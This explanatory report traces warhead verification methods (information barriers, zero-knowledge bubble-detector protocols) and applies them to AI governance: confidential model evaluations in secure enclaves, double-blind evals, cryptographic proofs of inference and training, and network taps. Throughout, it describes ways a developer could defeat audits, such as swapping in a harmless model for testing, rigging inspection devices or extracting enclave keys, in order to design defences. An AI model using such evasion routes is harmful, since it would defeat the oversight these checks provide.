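The warhead's owner, called the host in arms control, needs certification, the process of becoming confident that no secrets will leak. The inspector needs authentication, the process of becoming confident that the instrument works as designed and that the light reflects a real measurement. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) applies both terms to the whole inspection, not just the instrument, because even a perfect instrument would mislead the inspector if it were pointed at the wrong object.

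The host has to worry that an instrument the inspector brings will store or transmit the measurement. If the host supplies the instrument instead, a hidden switch could turn its indicator light green on command. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser warns that a host who builds the machine and controls its surroundings can design one that "always gives you a green light when you want it to". Building the instrument together doesn't fully solve the problem, because it will probably stay with the host between inspections, and the host could alter it then.

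The two sides also disagree about what should happen to the instrument after the inspection. The inspector would like to take it home and dismantle it, but it may now contain traces of the secret measurement. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that no information barrier had satisfied both sides in about thirty years of research.

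### The Trilateral Initiative

The most serious attempt ran from 1996 to 2002, when Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while its form was still secret. They first looked for a technology that could take unrestricted measurements but could not reveal any secrets. They found none and settled on information barriers.

The instrument would check attributes, meaning a few unclassified properties that both sides had agreed on. According to Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, these were the presence of plutonium, at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and a mass above an agreed minimum. The parties deliberately did not try to prove that an object was a warhead, which would have required a trusted example for comparison and raised much greater security concerns.

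Attributes are easier to negotiate than a full comparison but also easier to cheat. Glaser and his co-authors point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows which substitutes will pass. If the minimum is 2 kilograms, for instance, a host could remove plutonium from a heavier component until slightly more than 2 kilograms remained and still get a green light.

The working group also had to decide how much cheating would matter. It set the size of inspection samples using an informal standard of 1 per cent of the monitored stock, reasoning that a loss that large could signal a strategic change. In the earlier AI example, 1 per cent of a data centre's capacity was enough for a hidden training run.

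A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built one of the instruments, AVNG, and worked with American laboratories on its design. *Testing the AVNG* gives its mass threshold as 2 kilograms. *AVNG system demonstration* describes two modes: a secure mode, which measured potentially classified material and showed only the lights, and an open mode, which measured known, unclassified material and displayed everything. An inspector could use open mode to check that the instrument gave correct answers on samples above and below the thresholds, but this check could not rule out a hidden switch that worked only in secure mode.

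American scientists tried a different way to build confidence when they showed their own system to a Russian delegation. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* says the visitors chose which sample to measure again. The Americans also demonstrated that the system would shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier, then let the visitors examine the equipment. This access helps with authentication, but visitors cannot see a hidden switch inside a chip.

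*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports one known case in which the United States certified an information barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present. The visitors had no means of authenticating the barrier, so they had to take its result on trust.

The initiative ended mainly because governments lost interest. Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but their new administrations supported it less. In 2002 they declared the work a success and left it to each state to negotiate with the IAEA. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), those negotiations never took place.

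The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the mission. But Shea told the VCDNP seminar in 2014 that authenticating the instruments had remained unresolved. This is a serious gap because inspectors can't rely on the results of an instrument that only the host trusts, however well it protects secrets.

### Norway as a partner

The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them worked together to develop an information barrier. Kütt and Glaser describe two prototypes. One detected cobalt-60, a radioactive material that stood in for the contents of a weapon. The other measured the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240.

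The partners designed the second device in separate modules, using commercially available parts. A simple 8-bit microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, processed the data. The partners published the circuit diagrams and software so anyone could look for a hidden switch in the design. As with open designs for AI chips, an inspector would still have to check that the chips in the actual device matched the published design.

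### An inspection computer from the age of Pac-Man

Other information barriers were more complex than their designers had hoped. The American system built to support the Trilateral Initiative used five computers, and a later version ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead built a simpler instrument around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s.

Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. NVIDIA's H100 has about 19 million times as many. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502's circuits and built working replicas transistor by transistor, so little could be hidden in the design. A chip designer in the 1970s also could not easily have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection instrument that nobody would specify for another forty years.

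Instead of checking attributes, the Princeton instrument compares each object with a template, a reference measurement from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A detector sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges until it has counted 262,144 of them, which takes two or three minutes. If *M*ᵢ is the count in range *i* for the inspected object and *T*ᵢ is the template's count, the computer calculates

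$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

A small total means the two sets of counts are alike, and the object passes if the total is below an agreed threshold. Kütt and Glaser tested the instrument with a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and the same source plus a little caesium-137 as the fake. The instrument clearly distinguished the two over 150 measurements of each. Its program is about 4,000 bytes, small enough for a person to check line by line.

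The template is secret, and the host has to keep it without being able to change it. In the 2020 design, the host stores it on a punched card. When the inspector first sees the card tested against a trusted warhead, the instrument displays the card's hash. The inspector writes down the hash and compares it with the one shown at every later inspection. The hash is a commitment, like one an AI developer might make to a dataset or a model.

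Glaser and colleagues also leave room on the card for 208 bits of arbitrary padding, so an inspector cannot discover the template by guessing likely values and hashing each one. A developer would need the same precaution when committing to something with few plausible values. If a developer committed to a number of training steps without padding, for instance, an inspector could find it by hashing every number up to ten million.

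Kütt and Glaser have not completely solved authentication. A host could put a modern chip in a 1970s casing, so they want to develop ways to confirm a processor's age or use X-rays to compare it with the known circuit. An inspector would also have to check the instrument's newer parts, including a power supply and a converter that turns the detector's signals into numbers.

### A measurement that comes out blank

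An information barrier records the secret and is then meant to hide it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes never recording it. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe an inspection that begins with the inspector picking a reference warhead at a deployment site, where a fake is unlikely because the state relies on its deployed weapons. Later, the host places this warhead and the object under inspection in front of a neutron beam. Dense parts of a warhead block more neutrons than light parts, so detectors behind the warhead would normally record a picture of its inside.

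The detectors have no electronics. Each is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid that are ready to boil. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay in place until somebody counts them. A tube can therefore collect bubbles on different days, and nobody can tell afterwards which formed first.

Before the inspection, the two sides agree on *N*ₘₐₓ, the number of bubbles that a detector would collect with nothing in the beam. The host knows how many bubbles to expect behind a genuine warhead at each position, and secretly gives each detector enough bubbles beforehand to make up the difference:

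$$N_{\text{preload}} + N_{\text{expected}} = N_{\text{max}}$$

The preloads are thus a negative of the warhead's picture. Suppose *N*ₘₐₓ is 1,000 and there are four detectors:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles expected from the genuine warhead (secret) | 300 | 520 | 700 | 450 |
| Preload for the genuine warhead (secret) | 700 | 480 | 300 | 550 |
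| **Final count with a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Bubbles expected from a fake | 300 | 640 | 700 | 450 |
| **Final count with the fake** | **1,000** | **1,120** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

With a genuine warhead, the picture and its negative cancel out, so the inspector sees the same count in every detector. The inspector could have predicted that count before arriving, so it reveals nothing about the design. With the fake, one detector has 120 bubbles too many.

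Counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of *N*ₘₐₓ, or 32 bubbles here, so the extra 120 are nearly four times the typical variation. This variation must not reveal information either, so the host has to let the preloads vary naturally instead of setting each one exactly. The final counts then vary just as they would with no object in the beam.

### Letting the inspector choose

A dishonest host could try to prepare a negative of the fake. At position 2, it would preload 360 bubbles so that the fake's 640 would bring the total to 1,000.

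To prevent this, the host must offer two preloaded sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the inspected object. The choice doesn't affect an honest host, because the sets are equivalent. If a host has prepared a different set for each object, there is a one-in-two chance that the inspector will swap them. At position 2, the fake would then show 1,120 bubbles and the reference warhead would show 880. If the host prepares both sets for the fake, the reference warhead always fails.

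If every wrong pairing is detected, the chance that a cheating host goes undetected for *k* rounds is 1/2ᵏ, or about 3 per cent after five rounds. Slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

The calculation changes if there are more objects and the test sometimes misses a mismatch. Suppose the host presents *n* objects, of which only the reference is genuine, and a mismatch has a chance *β* of passing unnoticed. The host's chance of escaping detection is then at most

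$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For ten objects and a *β* of 10 per cent, this comes to 19 per cent, and the inspector can reduce it by repeating the test. Cheating also risks revealing the host's secrets, because a mismatched picture and negative do not cancel out.

### From metal cubes to nuclear resonances

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes, hidden under a hood, in place of a warhead. They used seven bubble detectors. A matching arrangement gave results consistent with an empty beam. Chance alone would produce a difference from the agreed count at least as large as the one observed 47 per cent of the time.

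The researchers then tested four fakes. The detectors easily exposed three of them: a mirror image of the arrangement, a version with an extra steel cube and a version with a steel cube missing. The result was less decisive for the fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would produce a difference at least that large about once in 77 tests, so the researchers suggested a tighter criterion or more testing.

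The experiment is good evidence that the physics works, but it used no nuclear material and tested the objects from only one direction with one neutron energy. Swapping one material for another is a natural way to fake a warhead, and it was the hardest change to detect.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at the American national laboratory Sandia, describes more practical problems. The test shows only that objects match, so if the reference warhead were an empty container, a hundred other empty containers would pass. The reference warhead also has to be present at each inspection, so inspectors must keep track of it for years, for example with seals.

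The reviewers also worried about honest mistakes. If the host placed a warhead slightly out of line, the picture and its negative would not cancel exactly, and the edges of the parts inside would begin to show. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the entire negative. The reviewers suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counted the bubbles, so the inspector would know that some count was wrong but not where it came from.

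Later experiments tried to distinguish materials more reliably. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) uses a method that can distinguish isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different atomic masses. The paper also warns that every measurement depends on an authentic reference.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a system that puts a secret filter in the beam along with the warhead, so the detector measures only the two together. Unlike the blank picture, this method reveals some information, because the inspector can work out the combined mass, which sets an upper limit on the warhead's mass. The researchers calculate that a filter with 1 or 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make that limit too high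 to be useful.

### Methods an AI inspector could borrow

The Sandia reviewers thought the inspector's last-minute choice was one of the most valuable parts of the proposal. This step doesn't depend on neutrons, so it could also be used to check AI hardware. An AI developer could supply ten supposedly identical devices for comparing hashes. The inspector would pick one at random to install in the data centre and take the other nine away to dismantle. The developer could keep the installed device permanently, which would settle who keeps an instrument that has handled secrets.

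If the developer has rigged *r* of the ten, and the inspector's laboratory has a chance *q* of recognising each rigged device, the chance that a rigged one goes into service and the laboratory finds nothing is

$$P = \frac{r}{10}(1-q)^{r-1}$$

| Chance of recognising a rigged device | One device rigged | All ten rigged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |

Random choice therefore works well against changes that a laboratory can find, but badly against a flaw hidden equally well in every copy, such as the altered dopants described earlier. The inspector could instead supply the ten devices and let the developer choose, but then the developer's laboratory would have to find any hidden transmitter.

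Simpler devices make *q* larger, which is the best argument for building them. A laboratory has a realistic chance of checking 4,237 transistors, but very little chance of checking 80 billion.

Joint construction lets both sides see the design and object to it before anyone has paid for the finished product. The Trilateral Initiative's working group wanted to extend this approach from instruments to whole plutonium conversion plants, built to plans both sides had agreed on. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, with a data centre that both sides have verified and that can check computations without exposing them. They think rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

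The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that timetable, but governments never put much pressure on the researchers to finish. The Trilateral Initiative stopped when political support weakened, before anyone had tried to use its instruments under a treaty. So the record is better evidence that authentication is difficult than that it is impossible.

### How a model differs from a warhead

Software avoids some of the difficulties of warhead inspection. A copy of a model is exact, so an inspector can keep the hash of a reference model and never has to guard the model itself. Comparing hashes also involves no random noise and takes almost no effort to repeat. If a cheat had an even chance of passing each round of a test, the chance of passing twenty rounds would be about one in a million. For warheads, the Sandia reviewers estimated that each measurement might take hours.

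But exact copying also makes cheating easier. A developer that deletes a forbidden model in front of an inspector may have another copy elsewhere, whereas a state that dismantles a warhead has one fewer. A hash also will not match a slightly modified version of the model. The warhead tests can allow for small manufacturing differences.

A more serious difference is that AI models have no identifying physical signature. Plutonium emits radiation whether or not its owner wants it to, and a fake has to imitate that radiation. The power and network readings described earlier can help distinguish broad kinds of work on a GPU, but they do not identify a model the way a gamma-ray measurement can identify plutonium. For this reason, Harack and colleagues think the central challenge in verifying rules on AI is making credible claims about computations. They would focus on the chips, which are physical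 objects.

Neither kind of inspection can show by itself that everything has been declared. Under the agreements Shea describes, Russia and the United States would have chosen which material to submit. A green light would have confirmed what was in the container, but not how much plutonium remained elsewhere. Similarly, checking the machines a developer declares would not show whether it has others.

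AI checks also need far more computing power than warhead inspections. The Princeton instrument only has to compare 12 numbers. Recomputing one-thousandth of the earlier example's training run would take 8 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this in a little over nine days. A 6502 would need about 25 million years, even on the generous assumption that it performs a million operations a second.

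Such a chip would be too slow even to hash a large model. At 1,000 bytes a second, hashing a 100-gigabyte model would take more than three years. An inspector would therefore need a considerably faster chip and have to accept that it would be more complicated.

Cankaya proposes using powerful processors to repeat the computations and much simpler devices to hash the data, compare the results and control what information could leave. The nuclear researchers' methods could help with the simple devices, but the powerful processors would still have to run the developer's model and would be far too complex for either side to examine transistor by transistor.

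## Confidential evaluations: the developer's weights and the auditor's questions

When a rule requires a model to pass a test, somebody has to own the computer that runs it. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. The auditor wants to keep the questions secret too, since a developer that has seen them can train its next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem and argues that current methods neglect the evaluator's side in particular.

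A trusted execution environment could let an auditor test a developer's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Both sides check the environment's attestation, the developer sends in the encrypted weights, the auditor sends in the encrypted questions, and only the agreed result comes out. Researchers have tried this at least three times with language models, each time on a different company's cloud.

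### A rehearsal on Microsoft's cloud

The non-profit OpenMined ran the earliest trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 in confidential mode for an AI evaluation between two organisations. Both organisations used public substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

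The machine belonged to Microsoft and combined an H100 with an AMD processor running SEV-SNP. Each organisation first published a mock version of its secret, with invented contents in the right format. A researcher used the mocks to write the test program, which both organisations read and approved. The model and the questions then travelled to the machine over encrypted connections. The machine ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

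The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues conclude that human agreement is the slow part, but the test was only five questions to GPT-2, so almost any procedure would seem slow in comparison. They also found gaps that would matter with a real model. The institute's side could see the model's full architecture, and in a larger cluster the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal more about its design.

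They say that nobody has to trust the cloud company, so either party could host the machine itself. TEE.fail undermined that claim a year later by showing that an owner with access to the memory can take the keys. Microsoft had little reason to take them here, since it was neither the developer nor the tester.

### An audit on Amazon's cloud

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete system built at the University of Cambridge. It ran in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so a third party again owned the machines, but the researchers acted as both developer and auditor. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a public Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. One tested general knowledge, one tested summarising, and one contained prompts that might provoke toxic replies.

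Nitro enclaves could not use a GPU and had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model by rounding each weight to 4 bits. They compared the enclave with an ordinary machine running the same compressed model on the same number of processor cores, and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits. Speeds and prices are per token, which is a word or part of a word.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | No enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
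|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary machine without an enclave. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times once the enclave can use one.

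The enclave itself barely changed the scores. Compression probably lowered them, because the 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on general knowledge, although it also had more room for text. This is a problem for a safety test, because the audited copy may look less capable of something dangerous than the model the developer later deploys. In the design, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one. The statement is good evidence of where the copy came from, but doesn't show that the two models behave alike.

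The paper acknowledges that everyone in this arrangement has to trust Amazon. It credits memory encryption with keeping out physical attackers, although Nitro, as described earlier, does not encrypt memory. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so each relying party can choose which attestation to believe. But the weights and questions would then be inside all of those machines, and a compromise of any one could leak both.

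### Gemini on Google's own machines

In August 2026 Google DeepMind put a commercial model through such a test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and one by Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts.

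Part of the concern was that a developer might train on an auditor's questions by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training data of about half of 31 models. An auditor who sends questions through a developer's ordinary service has to rely on the developer's promise not to store them.

Gemini ran on one H100 in a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, in Google's cloud. Google wanted to keep some of its program secret as well as the weights, but hidden code could copy out the auditor's questions. OpenMined's software lets a party hide parts of its code while the machine checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

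That check could not cover everything in practice, because Gemini depends on functions that Google has not published and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues list both as weaknesses to fix.

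They argue that an evaluator is safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. But the TEE.fail researchers took keys from TDX servers without Intel's help, and in this trial Google was both the cloud company and the developer, so the evaluators were relying on it not to attack its own machines. The trial is good evidence that a willing developer can keep test questions out of its training data, but it would not reassure an inspector who suspected Google of wanting to see the questions.

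### Choosing the host

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that in every earlier evaluation, one side had to take the risk of sending out its model or its questions. A trusted execution environment reduces that risk, but the owner of the machine still decides which side bears it.

| Owner of the machine | What a dishonest owner could do | Who has to trust the owner |
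|---|---|---|
| Developer | Read the questions, forge a pass | Auditor |
| Auditor | Copy the weights, forge a fail | Developer |
| Cloud company | Any of these | Both |

A developer that hosts the test and has an extracted signing key can read the questions and sign any score it likes. It can also run the real test and only read the questions, which leaves no false result to find.

If the evaluation runs on the auditor's machine, the developer becomes the relying party and the auditor has unlimited time alone with the hardware. The developer has more to lose, because an auditor can replace leaked questions but a developer can't take back a stolen model. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's weights in readable form just to protect a benchmark. A developer might accept its own country's regulator as host, but accepting a rival state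 would be reckless.

Confidential computing works best on the cloud company's machines, although that company could do the most damage of the three. The developer and the auditor are both its customers, as the technology's designers intended, and its guards keep both sides' engineers away from the memory. It also has less to gain from cheating, unless it has invested in the developer or depends on it for business. A regulator checking a domestic company could use this arrangement now. Under a treaty, however, the cloud company might have to obey one side's government, and two rival states would have trouble agreeing on which company to use.

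### The tested model and the deployed model

A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and offer its customers a different one. The attestation from the test would still be accurate, because it describes the file the developer submitted.

To try to close this gap, Schnabl and colleagues publish the audit's signed result in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave fetches that result, hashes the weights the developer has loaded, and stops if the hash doesn't match the result. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit score. A customer who receives a harmful answer could show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

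This works for customers whose software checks the statements. It does not cover requests that the developer handles on other machines, and a developer that uses a dangerous model only for its own research has no customers to check the statements. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of checking a test result from the task of checking where the declared models and outputs came from.

The inspector could spot-check the running service by collecting some of its replies and rerunning the same prompts on the model that passed. If one reply in a thousand came from another model, a random sample of 3,000 replies would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Someone other than the developer would have to collect the sample, for instance by capturing network traffic.

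The comparison is also difficult. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the rounding in a GPU's arithmetic depends on details such as how many requests it handles together. A tiny difference can change one token, which may then change every later token. The inspector would have to recreate the original conditions exactly or accept approximate matches, which would leave some room for cheating.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

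Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre where neither side would be alone with the machines. It would work alongside simple verification devices inside each country's ordinary data centres. The researchers assume a treaty may have to cover military and intelligence uses of AI, so they look for methods that do not require a state to reveal its secrets to anyone.

While a model is in use at the developer's site, the devices could record commitments to its weights and to a sample of its work. The inspector would later choose which commitments to examine, and the developer would send the matching weights to the shared data centre in encrypted form. The machines there would first check the weights against the hash. The inspector would then load the questions, and a program that both sides have approved would run the test and produce a short verdict. Because the hash dates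 from the model's actual use, the developer couldn't substitute a harmless model at the last moment.

The verdict has to be short for the same reason that nuclear information barriers show only a red or green light. If each test releases *k* bits and the parties run *n* tests, the verdicts can reveal at most

$$\text{Leakage} \leq n \times k \text{ bits}$$

A 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-weight model contains 32 billion bits. Suppose each test reports pass or fail in ten hazard areas, which takes ten bits. A thousand tests would then reveal at most 10,000 bits, or less than a three-millionth of the model, even if somebody had rigged the program to leak the weights. This limit covers only the content of the verdicts. A rigged program might also signal by finishing early or late, so the machines should release every verdict at a fixed time.

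Short verdicts also hide honest mistakes. If a fault made the program pass every model, nobody outside would see the replies that showed it. The parties could guard against this by also running the program on a model they both know should fail.

The shared site could be small. The Cambridge researchers measured 202 tokens a second on a GPU. At that rate, one GPU would take about 14 hours to answer 10,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each. The largest models need many more GPUs, but still far fewer than a training run. Baker and colleagues say governments still have to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Guards from both sides could watch one room around the clock, which they could hardly do for every server in a country. Trust in the room's machines would then depend much less on their signing keys.

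The developer would still have to send its model weights, its most valuable file, to a building it does not control. A government that would not let a model leave the country could insist on a domestic site, but the inspector would then have to trust that its own guards could always get in.

### Proofs that need no trusted host

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep its weights at home and still convince the inspector of a result. The developer first hands over a commitment to the weights *W*. It then proves that

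$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where *x* is the question, *r* is a random number that settles the model's choice of words, *F* is the published recipe for running the model, and *y* is the reply. The inspector checks the proof with ordinary software. No chip signs anything, so stealing an attestation key would not help a cheat.

Checking can be much quicker than repeating the work. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Working out the product in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The inspector can instead choose a random column of numbers *v* and test whether

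$$A(Bv) = Cv$$

This takes three million multiplications. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p*, as hours on a clock do at 12, a false *C* has at most a 1/*p* chance of passing. Solberg uses a *p* of about 2.1 billion. In a real proof, the developer commits to the three matrices without ever sending them to the inspector, then must answer challenges about random combinations of their entries. Solberg repeats such checks in larger number systems and puts the chance of a successful forgery at about 1 in 10³¹.

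The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion weights. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete replies from the small models GPT-2 and Gemma 3. Solberg's system, Sable, uses one GPU to prove inference by a model with 32 billion weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a much larger model.

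| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |

These speeds are not strictly comparable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that DeepProve's timer starts only after the system has run the model. By default, each FlashProve proof checks just one new token, while Sable checks the whole reply. The start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* found that the company had not named its proof method, so outsiders could not assess its security.

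Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. An audit with 10,000 questions of that length would cost $640 and take about 11 days on one GPU. That is cheap for an occasional test, but few companies would pay 40 times as much to serve every customer request.

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which two audits of 10,000 questions would produce, and therefore recommends Sable for public models. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden.

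Exact proofs also require whole-number arithmetic, which alters the model slightly. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. On two standard benchmarks, whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Unless the developer deploys the whole-number version, the inspector's proof applies to a model that is close but not identical to the deployed one, much as in the Cambridge audit.

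### Questions that work only once

These proofs protect the developer better than the auditor, because the developer has to run the model to make the proof and so sees every question. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the questions, so it can't train that model on them. The developer then proves how the committed model scores.

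For models with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation that Liang and colleagues measured took 131 seconds to prove, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. But each question works only once, because the audit reveals it to the developer, who can then use it to train the next model. An auditor with 10,000 questions who reveals 200 per audit could run 50 audits before having to write more. A government with classified questions about weapons could not reveal them even once, so it would still need a trusted execution environment or a shared data centre.

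### Proving a whole training run

Training is much harder to prove than a single reply, because it repeats the calculation millions of times and changes the weights at each step. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a large training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. The run in the earlier example, with 8 × 10²³ operations, took 1,000 accelerators a little over nine days. With that overhead, the same accelerators would need more than 12,000 years to prove it.

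*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only a random sample of the training steps. The developer would commit to its dataset, program and starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. When the auditor picked a step, the developer would repeat it and prove that the results matched the hashes. Storing the last hundred versions of a model with 405 billion weights for this purpose would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre.

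They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mostly for making the GPUs' arithmetic repeatable. The estimate excludes the cost of the proofs, and nobody has yet built the system. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or the later training that teaches a model to reason.

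A proof still requires physical equipment. Without outside monitoring, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that its data centre never carried out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want the auditor to own a device that records the traffic between servers. Like an attestation, a proof covers only the runs that the developer declares.

### What regulators ask for

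Regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, and according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the regulator learns how many operations were used from the developer. An American executive order with a similar threshold of 10²⁶ also relied on developers' figures until it was revoked in 2025.

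Standards for better evidence are at an early stage. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future laws could explicitly endorse attested audits, and that developers, rather than regulators, could then pay for them.

A natural place to try this would be the outside audits planned under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. An auditor could ask for the hash of the model used in each test and a signed statement that the public service had loaded the same model. Even at an honest company, this would catch an employee deploying the wrong version by mistake.

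## Network taps: a design that trusts no shared chip

Even a mathematical proof of a training run needs outside equipment to confirm that the run took place. One candidate is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya's 2026 working paper describes a verification system based on it. The inspector records everything that enters and leaves the developer's machines, later picks a sample of that traffic, and has computers repeat the computations behind it. This evidence doesn't depend on any key inside the developer's AI chips, so stealing a key would not help the developer forge it.

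The design has to protect both sides, because the developer may hide forbidden work with its government's help, and the inspector may use the inspection to steal the developer's models. Cankaya doubts that rivals can trust the same complex chip, so each side brings its own computers and checks the other's results. The records must also identify individual jobs, because the inspector could not tell from a total count of operations that somebody had used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign.

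### Following one request

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request travels over optical fibre to a group of a few hundred GPUs with no other connection to the outside world. An optical splitter at the boundary sends a copy of the signal to the inspector's tap. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other.

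The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small pieces in which networks carry data. It has no information about where the contract begins or ends, so one hash may also cover part of a technician's login or another customer's chat. Cankaya wants the tap's logic fixed in its circuits so that nobody can attack it through software.

The chatbot's reply leaves over the same link, and the tap hashes it too. The inspector receives only the hashes. A second splitter gives the developer a copy, and each side stores the hashes with its own record of when they arrived. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message. The developer keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.

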